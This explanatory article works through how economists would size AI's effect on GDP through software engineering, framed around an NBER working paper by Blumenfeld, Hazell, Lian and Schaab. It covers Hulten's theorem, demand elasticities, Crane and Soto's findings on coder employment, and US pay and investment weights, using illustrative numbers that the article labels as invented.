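# AI's effect on the economy through software engineering: the NBER working paper of September 2026

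## The paper and the terms needed to read it

The software engineering channel is the part of artificial intelligence's effect on the economy that comes from producing software with less human work. Banks, hospitals, carmakers and governments all depend on software that people have to specify, write, test and maintain. If AI lets the same people produce more of it, or fewer people produce the same amount, the economy gains. The size of the gain depends on how much of a country's output this work accounts for and how much of the speed-up carries through to the finished product.

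*The Macroeconomic Effect of AI: Sizing the Software Engineering Channel* is a paper by Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell, Chen Lian and Andreas Schaab. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private, non-profit American research organization, released it as Working Paper 35793 on September 28, 2026. A search found neither its abstract nor its full text, so no method or result below comes from the paper, and the worked examples use invented numbers.

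Lian is an assistant professor of economics at the University of California, Berkeley, and a faculty research fellow of the NBER. Hazell is an assistant professor at the London School of Economics. Schaab is probably an assistant professor at Berkeley, as listed on AcademicJobs, a careers site. RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, lists Schaab at Columbia Business School, but it relies on authors to update their own entries, so this may be out of date. Blumenfeld's institution is unconfirmed. Hazell, Lian and Schaab are macroeconomists, who study the economy as a whole, and much of their earlier work concerns inflation, borrowing and monetary policy.

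A working paper is a version that economists circulate for comment before a journal's referees have accepted it. The number 35793 is the paper's place in the NBER's series and doesn't mean that the NBER endorses the findings. The Federal Reserve prints a similar notice on its staff papers, including Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, which it describes as "preliminary materials circulated to stimulate discussion and critical comment". Publication in a journal can take a long time. Hazell announced a major revision of another joint paper with Lian, on why workers dislike inflation, in September 2024, and in June 2026 Lian's CV listed it as forthcoming in *Econometrica*. The same CV already included the software engineering paper, nearly four months before the NBER released it. Estimates can change between versions, so it helps to give the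 date when quoting a figure from a working paper.

### GDP and productivity in one bakery

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Only final goods and services count, so that nothing is counted twice. If a bakery sells households $500,000 of bread in a year and spends $200,000 on flour, electricity and other supplies, GDP includes only the $500,000, because the price of the bread already covers the supplies. The bakery's own contribution is the $300,000 difference, which economists call value added.

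The bakery's three workers each work 2,000 hours a year. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, so here it is $300,000 divided by 6,000 hours, or $50 an hour. If the owner raised all prices by 5 percent and changed nothing else, the dollar figures would rise but productivity would not. Statisticians use a price index, a series that tracks prices over time, to separate changes in prices from changes in how much people produce.

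Now suppose the owner buys equipment. The bakery's capital (its ovens, mixers and so on) grows by 15 percent, the three bakers work the same hours as before, and value added rises by 5 percent at unchanged prices, to $315,000. Labor productivity is now $52.50 an hour. But the bakers may be no better at baking than they were; they may just have more ovens. To find out, economists calculate total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all measured inputs, labor and capital together. They weight each input by its share of income. If wages take two-thirds of the bakery's value added and the return on capital takes one-third, then, approximately:

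TFP growth = output growth − (2/3 × growth in hours) − (1/3 × growth in capital)

For the bakery, that is 5 − 0 − 5, or zero. The extra bread came entirely from the extra equipment. Economists call such a rise in capital per hour worked "capital deepening." If the bakers had instead found a better order for loading the old ovens and got 5 percent more value added from the same hours and equipment, labor productivity and TFP would both have risen by 5 percent.

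This matters for software because people both produce it and use it to produce other things. An ordering program that the bakery buys and uses for several years counts as capital, just as an oven does. If AI makes that program cheaper and the bakery therefore buys a better one, the programmers who wrote it may show a gain in TFP while the bakery shows capital deepening. Two estimates of AI's effect on "productivity" may therefore be of different quantities, so it helps to check which of the two measures each one uses.

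An estimate of AI's effect on GDP may describe its level or its yearly growth rate, and the same finding can sound large or small depending on which is used. If AI leaves GDP 1 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, it has raised growth by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year.

### What economists mean by a channel

A channel is one of the ways a cause affects an outcome. For example, a cut in interest rates makes mortgages cheaper and tends to weaken the currency. Economists call these the housing channel and the exchange-rate channel, and study them separately even though both operate at once.

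People divide AI's economic effects in different ways, depending on what they want to know. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), from the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, lists three channels: inflation, the structural transition of the economy, and financial stability. This division suits someone concerned with the risks on the way to AI's benefits. The software engineering channel belongs to a different division, by the kind of work that AI makes more productive. Customer support and scientific research would be other channels in that division.

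All of these differ from the effect of building AI. Spending on the concrete, chips and electricians that data centers need can raise GDP before any programmer works faster. Liberty Street Economics reports that capital spending by America's largest technology companies exceeded their operating earnings for the first time in the third quarter of 2025. Carollo and colleagues, whose analysis runs mostly to June 2026, also found a surge in data center investment, along with higher prices for inputs such as memory chips. But they found only a small effect of AI on aggregate productivity growth, and attributed the recent pickup in productivity mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. A rise in GDP during an AI boom is therefore weak evidence on its own that the software engineering channel is large.

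The main reason to estimate one channel before the whole economy is that an economy-wide estimate requires a guess about nearly every job, including jobs where hardly anyone has used AI seriously yet. There is more evidence for software. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a June 2026 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, calls software engineering "the profession where AI capabilities are furthest along", with exceptionally rapid adoption and very few regulatory barriers. It argues that if AI has not caused mass layoffs even among software engineers, most other professions should be even better protected. That argument is about jobs, not output, but it shows why it is useful to start where AI has faced the fewest barriers.

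Software engineering has adopted AI rapidly and faces few regulatory barriers, so it is a poor sample of an economy that also includes nursing homes and building sites. It would be wrong to assume that the rest of the economy will see the same gain.

AI's effect through one channel is not necessarily a lower bound on its total effect, because some effects of AI could reduce output. For example, data centers could bid up the price of electricity or chips that other firms need. Channels can also overlap. When a bank's programmers use AI to build a better loan-processing system, one economist may count the gain under software and another under banking, so adding the two estimates would count it twice.

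### An activity, an occupation and an industry

"Software" can mean a kind of work, the people who do it for a living, or the companies that sell software, and these overlap less than one might expect.

*Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026) uses the computer scientist Ian Sommerville's textbook definition of software engineering, which covers every aspect of producing software: working out what the users need, designing the system, checking that it works, and changing it as needs change. On that definition, a machine that writes code has automated one part of software engineering. That paper places the hardest problems elsewhere, in understanding, coordination and judgment.

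Software engineering is an occupation, which statisticians define by the job people hold, whoever employs them. The software industry is a group of businesses, which statisticians classify by what they mainly produce. Its workforce is everyone those businesses employ, including receptionists.

| Person | Does software engineering | Is a software engineer by occupation | Works in the software industry |
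|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer at a software company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Programmer employed by a bank | Yes | Yes | No |
| Salesperson at a software company | No | No | Yes |
| Biologist who writes a program to analyze lab data | Yes, for part of the week | No | No |

People most often overlook the bank's programmer. That programmer may do the same work as someone at a software company, and AI may speed it up by as much, but a figure for the software industry leaves it out. Omitting the biologist's programming is a smaller gap for now, but it could widen because AI makes it easier for people who are not programmers by trade to produce working programs.

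In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) studied occupations that involve a lot of programming. They combined O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves, with the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. Employment growth in these occupations slowed sharply after ChatGPT came out. This could have happened because coders were concentrated in industries that were slowing down for other reasons, so Crane and Soto controlled for shocks to the industries where coders work. The slowdown remained, which they took as a sign of a shock to the occupation itself. The timing fits AI, but timing alone cannot rule out other causes that affected coders in the same period.

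Carollo and colleagues found that the firms producing AI models have grown so fast that they now make up a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output, which is roughly its total sales before subtracting what it buys from other firms. Some of the industry's growth therefore comes from selling AI, and is not evidence that programmers have become more productive by using it.

### The basic rule

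Bookkeeping makes up 4 percent of the bakery's costs. If a new program makes bookkeeping 25 percent cheaper, the bakery's total costs fall by 1 percent. However good the program is, the savings are limited by how little the bakery spends on bookkeeping.

The same arithmetic works for a country. The gain to the economy is approximately an activity's weight, meaning its size relative to GDP, multiplied by its productivity gain. If an activity has a weight of 2 percent and becomes 30 percent more productive, GDP rises by about 0.6 percent. Hulten's theorem, a result in growth theory, gives the conditions under which this rule holds and the exact definition of the weight.

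The rule explains how large time savings on individual tasks can be consistent with modest forecasts for the economy. *AI Productivity and Labor* (International Center for Law and Economics, 2026) surveyed studies of writing, customer support, software development, accounting, law and translation, and found that AI cut the time tasks took by 15 percent to more than 50 percent. Estimating the effect on GDP requires multiplying these savings by the share of GDP that such tasks make up. That share limits how much the economy can gain from them, as in the well-known estimate by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu.

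The weight and the gain also have to cover the same work. Suppose all of software engineering has a weight of 3 percent, and an experiment shows that AI makes programmers 30 percent more productive at writing code. Multiplying the two gives 0.9 percent of GDP. But if writing code is only a third of the work, the matching weight is 1 percent, and the gain is 0.3 percent of GDP. The larger figure applies the coding result to meetings, design and testing, which the experiment didn't measure.

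Forecasts of AI's effect on growth often differ because of inputs of this kind. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential forecasts from 2024, one by Acemoglu and the other by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both used the same formula for AI's effect on TFP, but they reached very different conclusions because they put different numbers into it.

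Even with the right inputs, the rule is an approximation, because it holds the weight fixed while the activity changes. If software becomes cheaper to make, firms may order much more of it, or they may order about the same amount and spend the savings on something else. In either case, the weight will no longer be the one used in the multiplication.

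## How gains in software engineering add up to a change in GDP

The rule of multiplying an activity's weight by its productivity gain comes from the economist Charles Hulten, who derived it in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978). Hulten wanted to add up productivity gains in an economy where firms buy from one another. A better way of making steel helps households only through the carmakers and builders who use steel, and most software reaches households in the same roundabout way. One might think that tracing the effect on GDP would require a map of who sells what to whom. Hulten's theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the producer's total sales are enough:

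change in GDP (%) = (producer's sales ÷ GDP) × gain in the producer's TFP (%)

If several producers improve at once, their effects add up. Economists usually write the theorem as

Δ ln Y = Σ λᵢ Δ ln Aᵢ

where Y is GDP at constant prices, Aᵢ is the TFP of producer i, and λᵢ is that producer's sales divided by GDP. For small changes, a change in the natural logarithm (ln) is almost the same as a percentage change. The formula holds the economy's total labor and capital fixed, so any rise in GDP comes from productivity alone.

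### Why the weight is sales and not value added

A hypothetical economy has one mill and one bakery. The mill uses only labor and sells the bakery $100 of flour. The bakery sells households $300 of bread, so GDP is $300 and the bakery's value added is $200.

If the bakers learn to get 1 percent more bread from the same flour and hours, households get $3 more bread and GDP rises by 1 percent. This equals the 1 percent productivity gain multiplied by the ratio of the bakery's sales to GDP, which is 1. Using the bakery's value added instead of its sales would give two-thirds of a percent, which is too low because the bakers have also made better use of the flour.

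Now suppose the mill produces 1 percent more flour, worth $1, from the same hours. In a competitive market, the price of a sack of flour equals what the last sack adds to the bakery's bread sales, so the extra flour becomes about $1 of extra bread, and GDP rises by a third of a percent. That third is again the mill's sales divided by GDP. The two weights add up to more than 1 without double counting, because if the mill and the bakery both improve by 1 percent, the bakery produces about 1.33 percent more bread.

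First suppose a producer becomes slightly more productive while everyone keeps doing the same job. The producer's output rises by a small percentage, and the extra output is worth that percentage of its sales. Then suppose some workers and materials move to other uses in response. If the economy was efficient to begin with, an hour of work added the same value everywhere, because otherwise someone could have profited by moving it. Moving a few hours therefore adds almost nothing, and nearly the whole gain comes from the initial rise in output. This reasoning is known as the envelope theorem.

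For software engineers, the weight depends on what AI has improved. If a software company gets 10 percent more from everything it uses, including its servers, offices and sales staff, the weight is the company's sales divided by GDP. But most studies measure what AI does for the engineers. One can then treat the engineers as a producer who sells labor to an employer, so their sales are their pay, and the weight is their pay divided by GDP. Weighting the engineers' gain by all software sales would assume that AI had made the servers, offices and sales staff more productive too.

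### When prices do not reflect costs

The second step of the argument fails if an hour of work is worth more in some uses than in others. Suppose software companies charge 20 percent more than their software costs to produce, while prices equal costs in the rest of the economy. If $1 billion of labor moves into software, the economy gives up $1 billion of other goods and gets $1.2 billion of software. This adds $0.2 billion to GDP beyond the gain given by Hulten's theorem. If labor instead leaves the industry because software is cheaper, that movement of labor lowers GDP.

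The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out a version of the theorem for economies like this in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium* (2020). They split the effect of a productivity gain into the direct effect of the technology and the effect of moving resources between better and worse uses. They attributed about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 to resources moving, mostly toward firms with high markups, so this second effect can be as large as the first. For software, the sign of the second effect depends on whether AI draws labor in or pushes it out, which depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper.

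### One gain, three answers

As an illustration, suppose that software engineers' pay is 2 percent of GDP and that AI raises output per engineer by 30 percent. These are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and not findings of Blumenfeld and colleagues. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine them:

- Direct multiplication: 2% × 30% = 0.60%
- Logarithmic version: 2% × ln(1.30) = 2% × 0.262 = 0.52%
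- Labor saved: 2% × (1 − 1/1.30) = 2% × 23% = 0.46%

All three would give almost the same answer for a gain of 1 percent, but they differ at 30 percent because each corresponds to a different response from software buyers.

Direct multiplication gives the right answer if every engineer stays, they produce 30 percent more software, and buyers value the extra software as highly as what they already had. These conditions are hard to meet. For example, a hospital that can afford only five software projects a year will probably pick the five most useful. If AI lets it afford a sixth, that project is likely to be worth less than the others.

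The logarithmic version applies Hulten's theorem only to small changes, which is how the theorem is stated. It splits the engineers' 30 percent improvement into steps of 1 percent, and because each gain builds on the last, about 26 steps are enough. If the weight is still 2 percent at every step, each step adds 0.02 percent to GDP, and 26 steps add 0.52 percent. The weight stays at 2 percent if buyers spend the same amount on software as before. In this example, the price of software falls by 23 percent and buyers take 30 percent more of it, so total spending doesn't change and no engineer has to leave.

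The labor-saved version applies if buyers want no more software than they had. A company won't want a second payroll system, for example, just because payroll systems have become cheaper. So 77 engineers can do what 100 did before, and the other 23 can do something else. All of the gain in GDP comes from what those 23 produce in their new jobs. If that work is worth as much as their old pay, GDP rises by 23 percent of 2 percent.

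Economists summarize these responses with the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else, which measures how readily buyers switch toward software when its price falls. An elasticity of zero means that they don't switch at all, and an elasticity of 1 means that their total spending on software stays the same. If one assumes that the elasticity (σ) is constant, that labor is the only input, and that workers can move freely between software and other jobs, then:

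GDP after ÷ GDP before = [0.98 + 0.02 × 1.3^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes 1.3 to the power of 0.02. It gives the following results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Change in the number of engineers | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −23% | 0.46% |
| 0.5 | −12% | 0.49% |
| 1 | none | 0.53% |
| 2 | +29% | 0.60% |
| 3 | +67% | 0.69% |

(The row for an elasticity of 1 has 0.53 and not 0.52 because the table converts logarithms into ordinary percentages.)

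Direct multiplication gives the same answer as an elasticity of 2. In this model, that elasticity means that when AI makes engineers much more productive, employers hire 29 percent more of them. So direct multiplication, which people often treat as neutral, is inconsistent with a forecast that AI will reduce the number of engineers.

The table also shows that the number of engineers is much more sensitive to the elasticity than GDP is. From the top row to the bottom row, the gain in GDP rises by half, while the change in employment goes from a loss of nearly a quarter to a gain of two-thirds. The elasticity therefore matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to study computer science, though it may not matter much to an economist who wants to know GDP to the nearest tenth of a percent.

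### Large changes

The gap between the three methods grows quickly with the size of the gain. Suppose AI eventually makes each engineer ten times as productive, and the weight is still 2 percent at the start. Direct multiplication gives a GDP gain of 18 percent, the logarithmic version gives 4.6 percent, and the labor-saved version gives 1.8 percent. If nobody wants more software, even eliminating all the labor of producing it could add only about 2 percent to GDP, because the labor saved can't exceed the initial weight.

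In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), Baqaee and Farhi extended Hulten's theorem to changes that are not small. They added a second term, which accounts for how the weight itself changes as productivity rises:

Δ ln Y ≈ λ × Δ ln A + ½ × (dλ / d ln A) × (Δ ln A)²

The first term is Hulten's. In the second, dλ / d ln A is the rate at which the producer's weight changes as it becomes more productive. If buyers hardly respond to a lower price, they spend less on the product in total, so the weight shrinks, the second term is negative, and each further gain adds less to GDP than the one before. If buyers respond strongly, the weight grows and the second term is positive. In the example with 2 percent and 30 percent, and an elasticity of zero, the second term lowers the logarithmic answer by a little under 0.07 percentage points, to about 0.46 percent, which is close to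 the labor-saved answer, as expected.

When Baqaee and Farhi put realistic elasticities into a model of the US economy, they found that these second-order effects made bad shocks worse and good shocks weaker. If a country lost half of its electricity, for example, the damage would be far out of proportion to what it spends on electricity, because factories and hospitals have little to use in its place. Doubling the supply would not do nearly as much good. Existing software may be similar. A bank could hardly operate without its payment system, but it would make only a modest saving if the system cost half as much to maintain.

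Demand for new software is harder to judge. Much of what programmers have produced in recent decades didn't replace anything, and nobody in 1990 would have said they were waiting for it to get cheaper. A low elasticity seems reasonable to assume over a year or two, but over twenty years it would imply that people run out of uses for software.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the small-change rule to a large change. The paper reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and projects from them that AI will raise productivity in affected tasks by 175.1 percent. It multiplies this gain by the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9 percent) and by labor's share of costs (57 percent), following a version of Hulten's theorem that Acemoglu used. The product is about 20 percent over ten years.

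The paper describes the 175.1 percent as "labor cost savings (or productivity boost)", but the two differ greatly for a gain this large. No one can save more than 100 percent of a cost. If workers produce 175.1 percent more per hour, each task takes 64 percent less labor. Combining that saving with the paper's other two numbers gives about 7 percent over ten years instead of 20, and the logarithmic version gives about 11. The choice of method would have mattered little for the older estimate of 27 percent, which Acemoglu took from early studies of call centers and writing tasks. With the same two numbers, that estimate gives 3.1 percent when used directly, 2.7 percent with the logarithmic version and 2.4 percent when converted to a labor saving. Using the productivity gain directly worked well enough while measured gains were small, but it becomes less reliable as AI gets better.

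The direct figure of 20 percent would still be right if demand for the affected work turned out to be very elastic. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* also notes that the true gain could be much larger if AI opens up new kinds of innovation. The experiments don't establish either condition, so one would have to argue for each separately.

The same problem of scarce complements arises inside software production, because new code is of little use until someone reviews it and releases it to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that three generations of AI coding tools together raised commits (saved batches of changes to code) by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that AI agents created a bottleneck in code review, where colleagues check each other's changes. With a weight of 2 percent, direct multiplication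 gives a gain of 3.6 percent of GDP using commits and 0.6 percent using releases. The formula should use the gain in finished software, because that is what the rest of the economy uses.

### Are employers hiring fewer coders?

Hulten's theorem holds total labor fixed, so it assumes that anyone who leaves software engineering produces something else. Whether this assumption matters depends on how many people leave, and in theory that number could be large or small.

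Crane and Soto, the Federal Reserve economists who studied coder employment, write that AI lets each coder finish tasks faster, so employers will need fewer coders if they need only a certain amount of code, but may need more if cheaper code opens up a much larger market. They think an increase is more likely in the long run than in the short run, because businesses take time to develop new products. TPRI (2026), a group at Boston University that studies technology and policy, argues that for decades better tools have made software cheaper and demand has grown by more than enough to make up for the labor saved, so the number of developers has risen.

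Crane and Soto first had to decide who counts as a coder to find out what has happened since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The O*NET database rates how important programming is to each occupation on a scale from 1 to 5. They took every occupation rated above 2.76, a group with 3.7 percent of US employment. The group is broader than software engineers and includes database administrators, web developers and astronomers. They also included software developers, the largest occupation in the group, although O*NET has no programming score for them and its list of their tasks makes it look as if they hardly code. Crane and Soto made this decision after checking how developers describe their own duties in surveys.

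Before ChatGPT, coder employment grew by about 4.9 percent a year, compared with about 1.3 percent for all private employment. Afterwards, coder employment grew by about 1 percent a year, a drop of 3.9 percentage points. In the industries that employ the most coders, growth fell from about 6 percent a year to roughly zero.

Technology companies had other problems in 2022. Interest rates began to rise in March, and people who had spent the pandemic shopping and watching films online were going out again. To control for these problems, Crane and Soto estimated how coder employment would have changed if it had risen and fallen with the industries coders worked in.

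Suppose 90 percent of coders work for software companies and 10 percent for banks. If employment grows by 4 percent at software companies and 2 percent at banks, we would expect coder employment to grow by 3.8 percent (90 percent of 4, plus 10 percent of 2). If it grows by only 1 percent, then the two kinds of employer, taken together, are using fewer coders relative to their other staff, and a slump in the industry can't explain the 2.8-point shortfall. Crane and Soto made this comparison for all industries, month by month. They left coders out when calculating each industry's growth, so that a fall in coder jobs would not lower the expected growth rate.

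Relative to this counterfactual, coder employment growth was still about 3 percentage points a year lower after ChatGPT than before. The result was similar in industries with many coders (3.6 points) and in those with few (3.0 points). Coders had already been falling behind the counterfactual by about 1 percent a year before ChatGPT, so the study's main finding is that this gap then widened faster. Over roughly three years, the slower growth adds up to about 500,000 fewer coder jobs, from a base of about 5.7 million.

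Crane and Soto tried the same method on the fifth of jobs with the least exposure to AI. If something else about 2022 was distorting the results, it should have affected these jobs too. They found no significant change in most versions of the test, but they found a slowdown of about 1 point when they left out 2022 and 2023.

They also checked whether the counterfactual produces sensible results for past technologies. Cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, but the number of tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980. Under the counterfactual, in which tellers kept their share of bank jobs, there would have been many more of them. Cash machines reduced the need for tellers in each bank, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Likewise, the method can detect whether firms want fewer coders relative to other workers, but it can't measure jobs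 that exist only because software became cheaper.

The headline number makes the finding look more secure than it is. When Crane and Soto made their group of coders about a quarter larger or smaller, most of the estimates were still negative, but about half lost statistical significance. The timing also doesn't fit the release of ChatGPT well. The gap between coders and the counterfactual widened significantly only in mid-2024, while a formal test for breaks in the trend picked out June 2022, five months before the release. Crane and Soto suspect that this test failed to distinguish the end of the pandemic from the start of the AI boom. A change in US tax law in 2022 also made companies spread their deductions for research spending, including developers' salaries, over several years. This raised the cost of employing developers in particular, so adjusting for industry would not remove its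 effect. Somewhat reassuringly, the slowdown also appeared in industries with few coders, where the tax change probably mattered less.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence later in 2026 and judged that AI's effects on the labor market had so far been small and somewhat mixed. That is compatible with a real slowdown among coders, because they make up fewer than one in 25 workers.

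Taken at face value, the shortfall of 500,000 is about 9 percent of coder jobs. In the model behind the table, a 30 percent gain in productivity and a 9 percent shortfall in engineers would imply an elasticity of about 0.6 and a GDP gain of 0.50 percent. This would put the short-run answer between the labor-saved version and the logarithmic one. The inference is rough, because the 30 percent is invented and coders are a broader group than engineers. The shortfall may also not come from productivity gains that firms already have. Crane and Soto point out that hiring and firing are expensive, so a firm that expects AI to replace some of its coders soon may stop hiring now. The economy would then have fewer coders and, at least for a while, no extra software.

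### If freed engineers do not find equally productive work

Crane and Soto expect that most of the 500,000 people in their result found other jobs, and some of the jobs may suit them well. A person who would once have become a coder might now become a manager who writes programs with AI's help. The statistics would show one fewer coder, though the person still uses their programming skills.

The evidence on wages is mildly encouraging. If many coders had only much worse jobs to go to, they would probably accept lower pay to stay, and coders' wages should have weakened. Crane and Soto found no break in average coder wages in 2022. However, if firms mainly stopped hiring beginners, the remaining coders would be older and better paid on average, which could hide a fall in what any given coder can earn.

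In the labor-saved version of the example with 2 percent and 30 percent, the whole GDP gain of 0.46 percent is the value of what the departing engineers produce elsewhere. If they produce 20 percent less in their new jobs, the gain falls to 0.37 percent. If half of them find equally good work and half find none, it falls to 0.23 percent. If none of them work, it is zero, because the country has the same software as before and nothing more. Employers would still save on wages, which would raise profits or lower software prices, but this would only move income from engineers to other people.

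In the logarithmic version, buyers spend the same on software as before, so no engineers have to leave. With an elasticity of 0.5, about 12 percent of engineers leave, and their labor is worth 0.24 percent of GDP. If none of them worked again, the gain would be about 0.25 percent instead of 0.49 percent. The less demand for software grows, the more the estimate depends on what happens to the engineers who leave.

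The shortfall of coders that Crane and Soto found suggests a realistic range for the gain. In the example, 9 percent of engineers' labor is worth 0.18 percent of GDP. If all the missing coders were idle, the gain would fall from 0.50 percent to 0.32 percent. If they all had jobs in which they produced 20 percent less, it would fall only to about 0.46 percent.

The milder outcome seems more likely, partly because coder employment kept growing, though more slowly than before. Many of the missing coders may therefore be people who never entered the occupation rather than people who lost jobs in it. A graduate who becomes an accountant instead of a programmer has few specialised skills to lose, while an engineer with fifteen years' experience of one company's systems may have skills that no other employer will pay for. In standard economic models, a productivity gain makes the average worker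 better off, but Crane and Soto note that the workers it displaces can suffer lasting losses in earnings. If pay reflects what people produce, those losses are also lost output and reduce the gain in GDP.

Time spent between jobs matters less to a long-run estimate. If the 23 percent of engineers in the labor-saved version each took six months to find equally productive work, the economy would lose about 0.23 percent of one year's GDP once, while the gain of 0.46 percent would recur every year. But an estimate for the next two or three years could easily miss half of the benefit. If firms let engineers go before their AI tools can replace them, GDP could fall before it rises.

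## How large software engineering is in the economy

The examples above set software engineers' pay at 2 percent of GDP, but the actual US figure is probably between 1 and 1.6 percent. *Occupational Employment and Wages* (BLS 2026), a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers, counted 2.15 million software and web developers, programmers and testers in May 2025, with average pay of $139,850. Their pay totaled $301 billion, about 1 percent of 2025 GDP, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA 2026) put at $30.77 trillion.

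The share depends somewhat on which occupations one includes. Software developers alone make up 0.8 percent. Adding computer systems analysts to the full group raises the share to 1.2 percent. All computer occupations together make up 1.9 percent, but they include more than 700,000 people who help users with their computers, few of whom write software.

The survey also leaves out part of what engineers cost. It excludes benefits, overtime, bonuses not tied to production and the self-employed, and its definition of pay doesn't mention stock awards, which are common at technology companies. The 2.15 million workers receive 2.8 percent of all wages in the survey. If they receive the same share of all labor income, including the pay the survey omits, and labor income is 57 percent of GDP (the labor share used in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*), their weight is roughly 1.6 percent.

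Software investment is spending on software that the national accounts treat as a lasting asset. BEA puts private software investment at $755 billion in 2025, or 2.5 percent of GDP. The Federal Reserve (2026) gives a broader total, at an annual rate of $901 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or 2.9 percent of GDP. The difference is probably mostly software that governments buy or write.

The software industry is larger still, though its size is less certain. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) puts software-producing industries at about 6 percent of the nonfarm economy, presumably by value added. If "nonfarm" means nonfarm business, which excludes government and is roughly three-quarters of GDP, their share of GDP is about 4.5 percent. A search found no recent BEA total for these industries' value added or sales, so the sales figure in the last row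 of the table is an estimate from value added that assumes a third of sales goes to suppliers.

| Possible weight | US figure | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of developers, programmers and testers | $301 billion (May 2025) | 1.0% (about 1.6% with benefits and other omitted pay) |
| Private software investment | $755 billion (2025) | 2.5% |
| Software industry's value added | About 6% of the nonfarm economy (2026 paper) | 4.5–6% |
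| Software industry's sales | No total found | 7–9%, if suppliers get a third |

The GDP and investment figures date from March 2026. BEA scheduled revisions for September 30, covering 2021 through early 2026 (*Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts*, 2026), so these shares may have changed in the second decimal place.

### Matching the weight to the gain

Suppose a software company has sales of $120 million. It pays suppliers $40 million, so its value added is $80 million, and it pays its engineers $20 million. AI then makes the engineers 30 percent more productive. If their pay reflects what they add, the gain is worth 30 percent of $20 million, or $6 million.

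One can describe the same $6 million as a 5 percent gain for the whole company, because it is 5 percent of sales. It is also 7.5 percent of value added. All three descriptions are correct as long as each percentage stays with its own base:

- 30% × $20 million of pay = $6 million
- 5% × $120 million of sales = $6 million
- 7.5% × $80 million of value added = $6 million

Multiplying the 30 percent from a study of engineers by the company's sales overstates the gain. It gives $36 million, nearly twice what the company pays its engineers. Multiplying a company-wide gain by the engineers' pay understates it. If AI made the whole company 5 percent more productive, that calculation would give $1 million instead of $6 million.

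A 30 percent gain for engineers is worth about 0.3 percent of GDP with the pay weight in the table, or 0.5 percent with the broader measure of pay. The figure rises to 0.7 percent when weighted by software investment, and to between 2 and 2.7 percent when weighted by the industry's sales. Even 2 percent of GDP is more than $600 billion a year, about twice the recorded pay of all these engineers. The weight is therefore the first thing to check in any estimate of this channel, including the one by Blumenfeld and colleagues.

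Engineers at some companies may add much more value than they are paid, either because the companies have the power to hold wages down or because other firms copy good software without paying for it. This could justify a larger figure, but the estimate should then include the gap between pay and value as a separate number, with evidence for it. Using sales as the weight assumes that the gap equals whatever the company spends on everything else.

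The industry's sales also include much that has little to do with writing software. Fleming's *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement* (2024) defines the software sector as software publishers, data processing and hosting companies, and firms that design computer systems for clients. In the 2017 Economic Census, publishers earned 81 percent of their revenue from software. Hosting companies earned only 2 percent from software and 52 percent from hosting, and a coding assistant doesn't make a rented server cheaper to run. Systems design firms earned 97 percent from labor services, so for them a gain in labor productivity comes closer to a gain for the whole firm.

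Software investment is the right weight when the gain is measured in new software, for example when the same spending buys 10 percent more of it. It is a poor weight for a gain found by timing programmers at work, because the price of a software license also covers servers, marketing and profit. Software investment also leaves out much of the maintenance programmers do.

### Hard cases

Own-account software, which organizations write for their own use, has no sale price, so BEA estimates its value from costs, as Fleming describes. BEA counts the programmers and systems analysts in each industry, multiplies by their wages, and subtracts the work that systems design firms sell to clients. It then multiplies by about 2.02 to cover other costs, and halves the result because it assumes these employees spend half their time on new or improved software.

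The last two steps almost cancel out. If a bank pays its programmers $10 million, BEA records about $10.1 million of own-account investment. If AI then lets the bank produce the same software with 23 percent fewer programmers, recorded investment also falls by 23 percent, until a price index corrects for the change in productivity. A fall in own-account investment could therefore mean that firms are writing less software or writing it more cheaply.

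Private investment in software totaled $693 billion in 2024, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment*. Own-account software, which organizations write for their own use, accounted for $97 billion of that, or 14 percent, according to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. Prepackaged software, sold in a standard form to many customers, made up 48 percent, according to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products by Type*. The remaining 38 percent was custom software that outside firms wrote for a particular client. The pay weight includes the people who write own-account software at banks and hospitals, but the industry weights don't.

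Contractors employed by a consulting firm are easy to count because their pay is in the survey and their firm's fees are in the industry's sales. The survey's employment and wage figures leave out unincorporated freelancers who work alone. Subcontracting inflates sales. If a bank pays a consultancy $1 million and the consultancy pays $600,000 of that to a smaller firm that does the programming, total sales are $1.6 million. Counting the full $1.6 million is appropriate only if both firms become more productive as a whole.

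Software from abroad should mostly be left out of the weight. If an Ohio bank hires an Indian firm to write software, the programmers' pay is part of India's GDP. When AI lets the firm cut its price from $1 million to $800,000, the bank saves $200,000 and Americans are better off, but the United States hasn't produced more software. US GDP at constant prices rises only if the bank uses the saving, or the better software it can now afford, to produce more. Software that American engineers write for foreign customers should be included, even though some of the benefit goes abroad through lower prices.

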